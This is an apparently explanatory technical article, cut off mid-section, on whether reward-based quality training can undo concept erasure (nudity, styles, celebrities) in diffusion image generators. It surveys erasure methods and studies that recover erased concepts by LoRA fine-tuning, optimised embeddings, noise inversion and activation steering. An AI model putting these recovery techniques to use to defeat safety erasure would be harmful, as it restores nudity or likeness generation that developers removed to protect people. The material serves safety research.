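# How training image generators for quality by reinforcement learning can undo concept erasure

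## Concept erasure and the training that follows it

Concept erasure changes the weights of a trained image generator to stop it from producing a chosen concept, such as a painter's style, a kind of object, nudity or a living person's face. The original model is the generator before erasure, and the erased model is the generator after erasure but before any further training. Developers usually go on to train the erased model for better-looking pictures or new subjects, and this training can bring the erased concept back. The common term for this return is relearning, whether or not anyone intended it.

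*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for updates made after erasure, counts "aesthetic updates" among the routine changes that can weaken an erasure. In its example, a company erases nudity from its generator and later trains the model on beach photographs or classical sculpture because customers want more attractive figures. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar case by erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open text-to-image model, and then training it on pictures of other celebrities. When the erasure method was ESD, a face classifier recognised the erased celebrities in 14.4% of images before the extra training and 95.0% after it. In a separate test on hate, harassment, violence and self-harm, the share of unsafe images rose from 54.7% to 84.0%. With another method, UCE, recognition of the celebrities rose only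 from 0.1% to 0.4%, and the share of unsafe images, which was already high after erasure, rose from 64.9% to 67.0%.

These figures come from supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a fixed set of captioned images. Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve image quality, rewarding the model for images with high beauty or preference scores. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that applies this kind of training to a model after concept erasure and checks whether the concept returns.

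### From noise and a prompt to an image

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the program takes an image $x_0$, draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and mixes the two in proportions that depend on a time step $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The network receives the noisy image $x_t$, the step $t$ and an embedding $c$ of the caption (a list of vectors that a text encoder computes from the words). It has to predict the noise. The denoising loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

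$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

The prompt usually gets extra force through classifier-free guidance. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, written $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, and moves further along the difference by a factor $\alpha$ greater than 1:

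$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)]$$

Many newer generators are flow models. Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 dev NVFP4, for example, is a rectified flow transformer with 32 billion parameters, according to its model card. A flow model predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which a noisy image should move towards a clean one. Its loss is again a squared error against a known target.

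In Stable Diffusion, the prompt affects the image through cross-attention layers. Each layer has two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, that turn a text embedding $c$ into a key $W_k c$ and a value $W_v c$. Each region of the unfinished image supplies a query $q$. The layer compares this query with every word's key, converts the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to that region. A word's key therefore determines where it affects the image, and its value determines what it adds there. Editing only these two matrices can change how "Van Gogh" affects the image without altering the rest of the network.

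### Erased Stable Diffusion

Erasure methods fall into two large families, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) labels fine-tuning and closed-form editing. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known fine-tuning method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. ESD needs the name of the concept but no images.

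The method starts from a wish about probabilities. Let $\theta^*$ be the weights of the original model and $c$ the concept. The new model should produce an image less often the more clearly the original would recognise $c$ in it:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{s}}$$

The exponent $s$ sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule lets one rewrite $P(c\mid x)$ in terms of the image distributions with and without the prompt. Taking the gradient of the logarithm then turns the wish into a statement about noise predictions, because a diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to a scale factor, exactly such a gradient. The result is a target for the new model's prediction when the prompt names the concept:

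$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t) - s\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)]$$

The bracketed term is the difference the concept's name makes to the prediction. With $s=0$, the model would treat the name like an empty prompt. With $s=1$, the default, the name shifts the prediction as far as it originally did, but in the opposite direction.

In each training step, the copy under training partly denoises random noise under the prompt $c$, which yields a half-finished image $x_t$. The frozen original then predicts the noise in $x_t$ twice, with the prompt and without it, and the program combines the two predictions into the target above. A gradient update reduces the squared difference between this target and the trained copy's prediction. *CRCE* (2025) classes ESD as self-distillation, since one copy of the model is trained on the predictions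 of a frozen copy. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps, one image at a time.

Guidance strengthens the effect when the erased model generates an image. If erasure has not changed the model's prediction without a prompt, the guided prediction contains the bracket multiplied by $-\alpha s$. At $\alpha=7.5$, the value in the paper's image-quality tests, the concept's name pushes the image away from the concept 7.5 times as strongly as it pulled the image toward it before erasure without guidance.

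ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention weights and suits erasing a named style, because it acts mainly when the name occurs in the prompt. ESD-u trains the other weights of the denoising network and suits erasing nudity, which a model can draw without any explicit word in the prompt. On 4,703 prompts that tend to provoke inappropriate pictures, an automatic detector found 796 images with exposed body parts from the original Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 134 from ESD-u at $s=1$, a reduction of 83%. Raising $s$ to 10 increased the reduction to 92%, but it lowered a classifier's accuracy in recognising ordinary objects in the model's pictures by 34%, compared with 7% at $s=1$.

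Gandikota and colleagues presented the removal as permanent and safe from circumvention, even by a user who has the weights. Such a user cannot delete an ESD edit as they could delete a filter from the surrounding code. But they can train the weights further, and the ESD experiments did not test the effect of doing so.

### Unified Concept Editing

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) involves no training loop. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, compute new matrices for the cross-attention layers directly. The editor lists the concepts to change, $E$, and the concepts to keep, $P$. For every $c_i$ in $E$ the editor also picks a stand-in $c_i^*$: "art" for an artist's name, the empty prompt for nudity. The old matrix's output for the stand-in, $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}}c_i^*$, becomes the desired output for the erased concept. The new matrix $W$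 should minimise

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i - v_i^*\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2$$

The first sum redirects the erased names, and the second holds the others in place. Because $W$ enters only through squares of linear terms, setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one line:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}}c_j c_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^{T} + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

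The same formula applies to both keys and values, and the edit takes less than a minute. However, the matrix in the right-hand bracket has no inverse when the lists contain fewer independent embeddings than an embedding has dimensions. *Empty SPACE* (2026) restates UCE with a third term that guarantees an inverse and helps preserve other concepts.

In the simplest case, the edit targets one concept $c$, and only a penalty $\lambda\lVert W-W^{\text{old}}\rVert^2$ holds everything else in place, as in an earlier method named TIME. The change to the matrix is then $(v^*-W^{\text{old}}c)\,c^{T}/(\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda)$. Its effect on another prompt's embedding depends on how far that embedding points in the direction of $c$, so the edit partly redirects a near-synonym but barely affects an unrelated word.

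UCE can erase many concepts at once, up to a limit. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The original model had an FID of 14.49, which rose to 15.09 after UCE erased 100 artists and to 72.40 after it erased 500. MACE, a hybrid method, trains a small module for each concept and merges the modules with a closed-form step.

It is less clear how well these methods work on flow models. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) says that UCE can be applied to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) describes ESD as fundamentally incompatible with the noise schedule of Stable Diffusion 3, a flow model, but Alam and colleagues report results for ESD on that model, so the incompatibility is probably an implementation problem. *EraseAnything++* (2026) presents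 an erasure method designed for flow-matching transformers.

### Why developers erase, and why they train again

An alternative to concept erasure is to keep unwanted images out of the training set. *VisualErase* (2026) notes that collections scraped from the web are still difficult to filter exhaustively, and retraining if the filter misses something takes a lot of compute. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data without explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours, according to a figure cited in the ESD paper. That model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4. Its successor, Stable Diffusion 2.1, had a looser filter and showed 23.28% more nudity detections than the original model in the comparison in the tests of *SafeRedir* (2026).

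A controlled experiment supports this. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same text-to-image model on several collections that differed only in size and in their share of unsafe images. Even when they removed every image flagged by any of four automatic judges, 13.6% of the outputs were unsafe. Filtering did help, and it didn't measurably reduce quality. But developers can filter only for what someone has thought of beforehand, and artists usually complain after release. Erasure can address such a complaint in minutes or hours. It is also built into the weights that the developer publishes, unlike a safety checker that blanks out finished pictures.

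Companies do something similar with current models. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev* model card reports filtered pre-training data followed by several rounds of targeted fine-tuning against abuse. For an earlier model, FLUX.1 Kontext, the company said such rounds were for "inhibiting certain behaviors and concepts in the trained model", which comes close to a definition of erasure. Black Forest Labs (2026) reports that targeted mitigations after the main training cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98% before release, but gives no breakdown by method. Its *Training Data Disclosure* (2026) lists safety mitigations and reinforcement learning among the uses of its data without giving their order, which matters because only training that comes after a mitigation can undo it.

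Developers have good reasons to keep training a model after erasing a concept from it. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that updating an existing model costs far less than building a new one, so deployed models tend to be updated repeatedly. Erasure may also damage image quality, which further training can repair. Alam and colleagues took models that had been erased or otherwise made safe by eleven methods and fine-tuned them on harmless captioned images. FID improved in every case, by 4.9 points for ESD, 11.3 for UCE and 216.8 for EraseDiff, which had badly damaged quality. A developer who checked only quality scores would consider all of these updates successful.

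The person who trains a model after a concept has been erased is often not the one who erased it. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) highlights companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface, and users who adapt a model for their own harmless purposes, often without knowing that fine-tuning can weaken its safeguards.

### Two kinds of forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when later training overwrites a behaviour that a network learned earlier. It can happen without anyone intending it, because gradient descent changes the weights in whatever way reduces the current training loss. If the current data never require the old behaviour, the loss does not penalise forgetting it.

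Erasure uses this weakness and aims to make the model forget one concept while keeping everything else. Heng and Soh's Selective Amnesia, which Carter (2025) summarises in *ACE*, explicitly treats the task as controlled forgetting. It fine-tunes the model away from the concept, while a penalty called Elastic Weight Consolidation discourages changes to the weights that matter most for other content.

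After erasure, the suppression is itself a recently learned behaviour. An ESD model has been trained for only 1,000 steps to produce a deflected prediction when prompted with a certain name. If the next round of training includes neither that name nor anything that reinforces the deflection, the model may lose the suppression as it would any other unused skill, and the concept may return. Losing the suppression restores the concept only if the model can still draw it. Liu and Zhang (2025) argue in *Erased or Dormant?* that it largely can, because the usual methods suppress a concept only for a limited set of prompts.

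### Supervised fine-tuning and reward training

Supervised fine-tuning continues training the model with the original denoising loss on a new, fixed set of captioned images. A developer who wants better-looking output collects attractive pictures and trains the model on them. Training can change all the weights, only those in the cross-attention layers, or none of the existing ones. The last option, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W+BA$. For a 1,280 by 1,280 matrix and a rank of 4, LoRA trains 10,240 numbers instead of 1.6 million.

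Freezing the weights does not by itself preserve an erasure, since the added matrices can counteract it. To restore an erased style deliberately, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) attached rank-4 matrices to the attention layers of models from which Van Gogh's style had been erased, and trained the matrices for 100 steps on Van Gogh imitations generated by the original model. Afterwards, the erasure rate, which falls as a detector finds the style more often, was between 1.5% and 18.5% for ESD, UCE and two other methods. It was still 72.5% for a model erased with AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts. Because the training images showed the erased style, the experiment shows how quickly a few added weights can reverse an erasure but provides little evidence about training on harmless data.

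In reward training, the model generates images from a list of prompts, and a second network, the reward model, scores them for beauty, human preference or fit to the prompt. Training then makes high-scoring images more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes a current example in which the generator produces a group of images for each prompt and each image's score counts relative to the rest of its group. One reward model scores beauty and another scores agreement with the text. A KL penalty discourages the generator from drifting away from a frozen reference model. Because the generator makes its own training images, a developer who wants clean data at this stage can filter the prompts and the human votes used to train the reward model, but has no fixed image collection to clean.

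## What erasure leaves in the weights

How easily an erased concept returns depends on how erasure changed the weights, especially whether the model can still generate the concept.

### Removed or disconnected knowledge

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways erasure could work. In destruction-based removal, the model loses the ability to draw the concept, so images of it become unlikely whatever the input. In guidance-based avoidance, the model keeps that ability, but the concept's name no longer steers the image towards it. Ordinary test pictures can't show which has happened. A model that avoids dogs produces a coherent picture of something else for the prompt "dog", but a model that has lost the ability to draw dogs might do the same, since models draw something coherent even when the prompt is a random string of letters.

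By construction, ESD and UCE look more like avoidance, since UCE edits only the cross-attention matrices and ESD's loss concerns only the predictions made under the concept's name. Liu and Zhang express the limitation formally. Let $C$ be the prompts that an erasure targets and $X$ the set of images that show the concept. A perfect erasure of this kind achieves

$$P_\theta(x\in X\mid c)=0 \quad\text{for every } c\in C.$$

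This places no condition on prompts outside $C$, or on a model whose weights differ slightly from $\theta$. If a small change $\delta$ to the weights and some prompt $c'$ give $P_{\theta+\delta}(x\in X\mid c')>0$, Liu and Zhang conclude that the concept was never really removed. Taken literally, the criterion is too strict to be useful, since "small" is undefined and almost any image model gives almost any picture a probability above zero. The practical question is how much training it takes to bring the concept back.

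If erasure removed a model's knowledge of a concept, relearning the concept should take about as long as it would in a model that never had it, and training on unrelated images should not restore it. If erasure only disconnected the knowledge, a few training steps on the concept should restore it. Training on unrelated images might also restore it, because the disconnection is a small change to weights that this training also changes.

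### A test in very small networks

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) checked both predictions in two-layer networks small enough for a person to read the weights. Each network learned to tell whether a set of true-or-false variables satisfied a formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". Each bracketed clause stood for a concept.

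Kodama and colleagues erased a clause from a network in one of three ways. Gradient ascent trains the network to raise its loss on that clause. The task-vector method trains a copy to recognise the clause better, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. Distillation trains a second network to imitate the first on the other clauses only. They then trained the erased networks further and counted the epochs (passes through the data) until each network again recognised 80% of the cases that satisfied the erased clause.

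| Erasure method | Distance of the clause's weights from the original | Median epochs, training on the erased clause | Median epochs, training on other clauses | Runs with no return after 60 epochs on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | up to 0.002 | 7 | 37 | 54% |
| Task vector | up to 0.017 | 10 | 14 | 17% |
| Distillation | about 1 | 17 | none | 100% |

The distance is cosine distance, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. Distillation produces the network closest to one that never had the clause, and that network relearned the clause only about half as fast as the others. The methods differed much more after training on other clauses, which never restored the erased clause after distillation but often restored it after the two shallow erasures.

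The unrelated training could have restored the clause by changing the weights at random or by reversing the erasure. Kodama and colleagues tested this by comparing the change from the erased to the retrained network with the change that would have restored the original exactly. After task-vector erasure and training on unrelated clauses, between 96% and 100% of the weights' movement lay along the line of the erasure. For a clause of four variables, a random direction would average about 42%. The measure doesn't distinguish forward from backward movement along that line, but the clause returned, which suggests that the weights moved backward. They propose that clauses share features inside the network, so training on one clause moves the shared weights back towards their old values.

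This is ordinary supervised training on a toy problem, and Kodama and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for large models. But it gives a mechanism by which harmless data could undo an erasure.

### Restoring objects and styles by fine-tuning

For image generators, the most direct evidence comes from Liu and Zhang, who used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion v1.4. They then tried to restore the erased concepts with two kinds of further training. One was 500 steps of DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures. The other reversed ESD's training target to strengthen the concept, and took about 200 steps. Neither method used a reward model. The table gives the average share of images in which a classifier recognised the object.

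| Erasure | Original model | Erased model | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

For reversed ESD on the UCE models, the paper's text gives 59.0%, but the results for the ten objects average 48.8%. In a timing test on the cassette player, each method finished in under seven minutes on one graphics card. Recovery varied widely across objects. After UCE, reversed ESD raised recognition of the French horn from 2.5% to 99.3%, but that of the tench, a fish, only from zero to 4.5%.

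Such quick recovery fits the disconnection account, but DreamBooth can also teach a model things it has never seen. Liu and Zhang had no control model that had never learned the concept, so it is hard to tell whether the erased models recovered it or learned it again. For styles, the average CLIP similarity, which measures how well a picture matches a text, was 0.219 for the original model, 0.093 after ESD and 0.666 after DreamBooth. The last score is three times the original, which suggests that the model learned from the pictures supplied.

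Reversed ESD brought the style score back to 0.217, almost exactly the original value, and recognition of objects erased with ESD also returned to about its old level. This is better evidence that the knowledge survived, since the training target comes from a model's own noise predictions. However, the equation for that target does not make clear whether the original or the erased model supplies them. If the original does, the training would have retaught the concept to the erased model.

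### Starting noise and text embeddings

Other researchers have looked for surviving knowledge without changing the weights. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues started with existing pictures of erased concepts. They worked backwards from each picture to find starting noise that the erased model, given the picture's caption, would turn into that picture. They covered nine erasure methods and six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench.

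A model might reproduce almost anything from sufficiently strange noise, so they also measured how ordinary the recovered noise was. Their relative distance is

$$d=\frac{D(\text{noise for erased pictures},\ \text{normal noise})}{D(\text{noise for ordinary pictures},\ \text{normal noise})}$$

where $D$ compares how likely the two kinds of noise are. A value near 1 means that pictures of the erased concept need noise no stranger than other pictures do. Thorough erasure should give a large value, and Rusanovsky and colleagues illustrate it with a distance of 43. The highest they measured was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, and many erased models scored close to the original. Reconstructions were generally good, at about 25 decibels or more on PSNR, a measure of pixel-by-pixel agreement. For a sample of five pictures per concept, they also found at least ten widely separated noise inputs for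 each picture, so blocking one input would leave others.

Working backwards in this way may be too powerful a test, because a general skill with shapes and textures could reproduce a church without any knowledge of churches. Rusanovsky and colleagues raise this objection. To test it, they cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and tried to reproduce the result. The match was poor, at 15 decibels, and the noise was less likely than for the intact picture. This shows that the method can't reproduce everything equally well. But a shuffled picture is much odder than a picture of an unfamiliar object, so the result only partly answers the objection.

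Text embeddings provide separate evidence. Some safety tools steer each image away from a list of forbidden words during generation. Shin, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, reported that these tools gave little or no benefit on versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 from which a method called DUO had erased nudity or violence. Shin and colleagues reasoned that the erased models no longer responded to the words but might still respond to other points in the embedding space. For each model, they found an embedding that still represented the harmful content and gave it to the safety tool in place of the words.

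On a set of prompts designed to provoke nudity, one of the DUO models produced safe images 71.6% of the time. Adding a safety tool that used words didn't change that figure, but using the same tool with the recovered embedding raised it to 98.9%. The images also differed more from what the original model would have produced, which may account for part of the gain. An embedding taken from one DUO model also worked on others with stronger or weaker erasure, and in the original model it produced a harmful image. Erasure had evidently left part of the original mapping from embeddings to images intact. People who want an erased concept back can often exploit such remnants.

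### Objects, nudity and styles

None of these experiments compares kinds of concept well. Liu and Zhang scored objects and styles on different scales. In the noise experiment, reconstructions of nudity and parachutes were more accurate than those of Van Gogh's paintings and churches. But Rusanovsky and colleagues attribute this to the paintings' fine brushwork and the churches' bricks, which are harder to reproduce in any case.

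Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, offer a better comparison, with thirteen concepts and six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They recorded how the original model's internal activations differed between matched prompts, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once, helped them pick out the features whose response to the concept had weakened after erasure. From these they built a fixed direction $v$ and added it to the erased model's activations $h$ during generation:

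$$h' = h+\alpha v$$

A concept counted as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than after adding a random direction. Objects and nudity were recovered in 26 of 28 combinations of concept and method, copyrighted characters and logos in 9 of 20, and styles in 5 of 19. All five style recoveries were of Seurat.

The contrast may be due to the test as much as to the erasure. A denser direction, averaged over all the activations, worked better for styles and brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh and Monet. Detectors also sometimes responded to cat fur when there was no cat in the picture. In a fresh test of cats after UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for the random direction, but this difference was smaller than the 20-point margin. The direction $v$ also comes from the original model, so Shi and colleagues can't tell how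 much of the concept was still in the erased weights and how much they had put back. The experiment does show that the erased network can still turn such a signal into a recognisable picture, and does so more readily for objects and nudity than for styles.

### Deeper erasure and its cost

Some erasure methods leave much less of the concept in the weights. Lu and colleagues tested seven methods in several ways on ten objects and three styles. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept in images generated from an ordinary prompt, from an embedding optimised to bring the concept back, and after the original model had run the first 5 of 50 steps. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts.

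| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised embedding | After 5 steps by the original | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 52.2% |

STEREO searches for prompts that still produce the concept and then trains against them. In the two recovery tests, STEREO, gradient ascent and the task-vector method resist recovery far better than UCE and the two versions of ESD, but they also do worse on unrelated concepts. Part of this resistance may come from general damage, since a model that fails on many ordinary subjects will also tend to fail on the erased one. Even these erasures weren't complete. When the original model ran the first 10 generation steps,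 the concept reappeared in 21.2% of STEREO's images, and extra noise during generation sometimes brought back a church after STEREO or gradient ascent.

Lu and colleagues did not train the models further after erasure, so the table can't show whether deep erasure would survive such training. Kodama and colleagues' small networks give a reason to doubt that it would. Gradient ascent appeared to destroy the concept in Lu and colleagues' tests, but it barely moved the weights in the small networks, and unrelated training restored the clause in almost half the runs.

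Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that erasing one concept mainly damages others close to it in concept space. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, measured this damage with EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts grouped with their close relatives. After erasing an object such as a cat, they prompted the model for similar things, such as tigers and cheetahs. CLIP, used as a classifier, recognised these in 85.0% of the original model's images, 82.7% after UCE, and between 64% and 67% after ESD and three other methods. UCE was also the least effective at erasing the target, which CLIP still recognised in 41.8% of images. When the erased concept was an artist, recognition of similar painters fell further, from 69.0% to 61.0% after UCE and to 22.8% after Receler, a method that trains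 against adversarial prompts.

Picture quality also fell. For concepts related to "cat", an automatic aesthetic score dropped from 80.9 to between 71.8 and 73.8, depending on the method. Eleven human judges mostly preferred the original model's pictures of concepts that nobody had meant to erase.

Amara and colleagues tried to limit the damage by adding similar animals, such as tigers and panthers, to the list of concepts the erasure should preserve. This improved the pictures of those animals, although some distortions remained. But as the list grew, the model gradually began to generate cats again.

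## How reward training can undo erasure

Most erasure methods leave part of the concept in the weights. The formulas of reward training suggest four ways it could return: amplification of rare images, normalisation of scores within a group, weights shared between prompts, and a KL penalty measured from the wrong model. All four are derived from the formulas. The experiments that introduced the training methods started from ordinary models with no concept erased, so they could not have shown an erased concept returning.

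### One training update

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which treats the drawing of a picture as a series of small decisions. At each denoising step, the network takes the noisy image $x_t$ and the prompt $c$ and computes a mean $\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)$ for the next, slightly cleaner image. The sampler then adds a little Gaussian noise to that mean. Each step is therefore a random draw from a known distribution:

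$$p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

This makes it possible to calculate how probable each step was, although the exact probability of the finished image is out of reach.

One update goes as follows. The program takes a batch of prompts, has the model draw images for them and stores every intermediate stage. A reward model gives each finished image $x_0$ a score $r(x_0,c)$. The program subtracts the average score for that prompt and divides by the standard deviation, which turns the score into an advantage: positive for an image that beat the usual result for its prompt, negative for one that fell short. A gradient step then changes the weights so that the denoising steps behind high-advantage images become more probable and those behind low-advantage images less so. With the raw score in place of the advantage, the gradient of the expected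 reward $J$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_0,c)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

The logarithm of a Gaussian density is, up to a constant, $-\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\rVert^2/2\sigma_t^2$, so making a step more probable means moving the predicted mean towards the image that the sampler drew. The score only multiplies this update, by the same factor for every step of the image. If a picture scores well for its lighting and also contains an erased object, the update reinforces the steps that drew the object along with the rest.

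Generating images takes most of the training time, so DDPO can use each batch for several gradient steps. The weights change after the first gradient step, so DDPO multiplies each term by the ratio of the new to the old probability of the denoising step. It also clips this ratio to keep each update small. Black and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model used in most erasure experiments, with 256 images and four gradient steps per round. Their aesthetic reward came from a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. Training on the names of 45 animals changed the model's output from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings, and the average score for the prompt "wolf" rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 scored images.

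### The KL penalty

DDPO has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. Black and colleagues picked by hand the last version of each model before its pictures deteriorated. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, instead subtract a KL penalty from the reward. In slightly simplified notation, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)-b\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\big)\right]$$

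The reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the pre-trained generator, and $b$ sets how much the reward must increase to offset a given departure from it. Ideally the penalty would measure the difference between the two models' finished images, but that difference has no usable formula. The penalty instead uses a sum over steps, which Fan and colleagues proved is never smaller than that difference. When both models' steps are Gaussian with the same variance, each term in the sum is the squared distance between the two predicted means, divided by $2\sigma_t^2$.

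Fan and colleagues compared DPOK with supervised fine-tuning on 20,000 images generated in advance by Stable Diffusion v1.5 and weighted by their scores. DPOK reached higher rewards, and the supervised model produced oversaturated images more often. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to where the training images come from. DPOK trains on new images from the current model in every round, so if a kind of image becomes slightly more common in one round, the next round has more examples of it to train on. This feedback, which supervised training on a fixed set lacks, matters for an erased concept that is rare at the start.

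### Groups of images in Flow-GRPO

Flow models need an extra step, because they normally follow a fixed path from noise to image, so there are no step probabilities to raise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, add noise at every step and adjust the velocity so that the overall distribution of images at each noise level stays the same. For each prompt, the model then draws a group of $G$ images, and the advantage of image $i$ is

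$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The rest of the method resembles DDPO with DPOK's penalty. It multiplies the advantage by a clipped probability ratio, and a KL term penalizes distance from a reference model. To save time, training uses 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, a reward model built from human choices between pairs of images. Removing the KL term didn't reduce image quality, but it made the images much less varied.

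### Preference pairs and direct gradients

Diffusion-DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor new images. It trains on a fixed collection of pairs, each with an image that people preferred, $x^+$, and one they rejected, $x^-$. Write $\ell_\theta(x)$ for the model's squared error in predicting the noise added to image $x$, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for the reference model's error. The loss, which *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out, is

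$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(-\beta T\omega_t\Delta\big),\qquad \Delta=\big[\ell_\theta(x^+)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x^+)\big]-\big[\ell_\theta(x^-)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(x^-)\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $T$ the number of denoising steps and $\omega_t$ a weight for the noise level. The loss falls when the model improves on the reference more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) gives the reward implied by this loss as $\beta\log(p^*/p_{\text{ref}})$, plus a term that does not affect comparisons between images for the same prompt. Diffusion-DPO therefore aims for the same kind of optimum as DPOK. But its training images come from a collection, perhaps drawn by other generators. If a preferred image shows the erased concept, training on it can teach the model to draw that concept,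 even if the model would never have drawn it before.

If the reward model is differentiable, a program can also send the gradient straight through it. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) names ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp as methods of this type. They treat the finished image as a function of the weights and apply the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\theta r=\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}$$

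DDPO can only make images the model has already generated more or less likely. Direct backpropagation calculates how to change the pixels to raise the score, so it could in principle move an image towards an erased concept before any sample shows it. However, the gradient only describes the effect of small changes, and a small change to a clothed figure that improves the score need not lead to a nude one. DRaFT can limit backpropagation to the last few denoising steps. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that early steps settle which kind of picture emerges and late steps add fine detail. Training through only the late steps might therefore restore brushwork more easily than a missing object, although changes to the shared weights also affect the early steps.

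### Amplification of rare images

The KL-regularised objective has an exact solution, which shows what happens to images that the erased model seldom draws. For one prompt, treat $p$ as a list of probabilities, one for each possible image. Training maximises

$$\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)-b\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(x)$ to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to one, gives

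$$p^*(x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/b}$$

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to explain why reward training makes pictures less varied. When $b$ is low, the exponential turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability.

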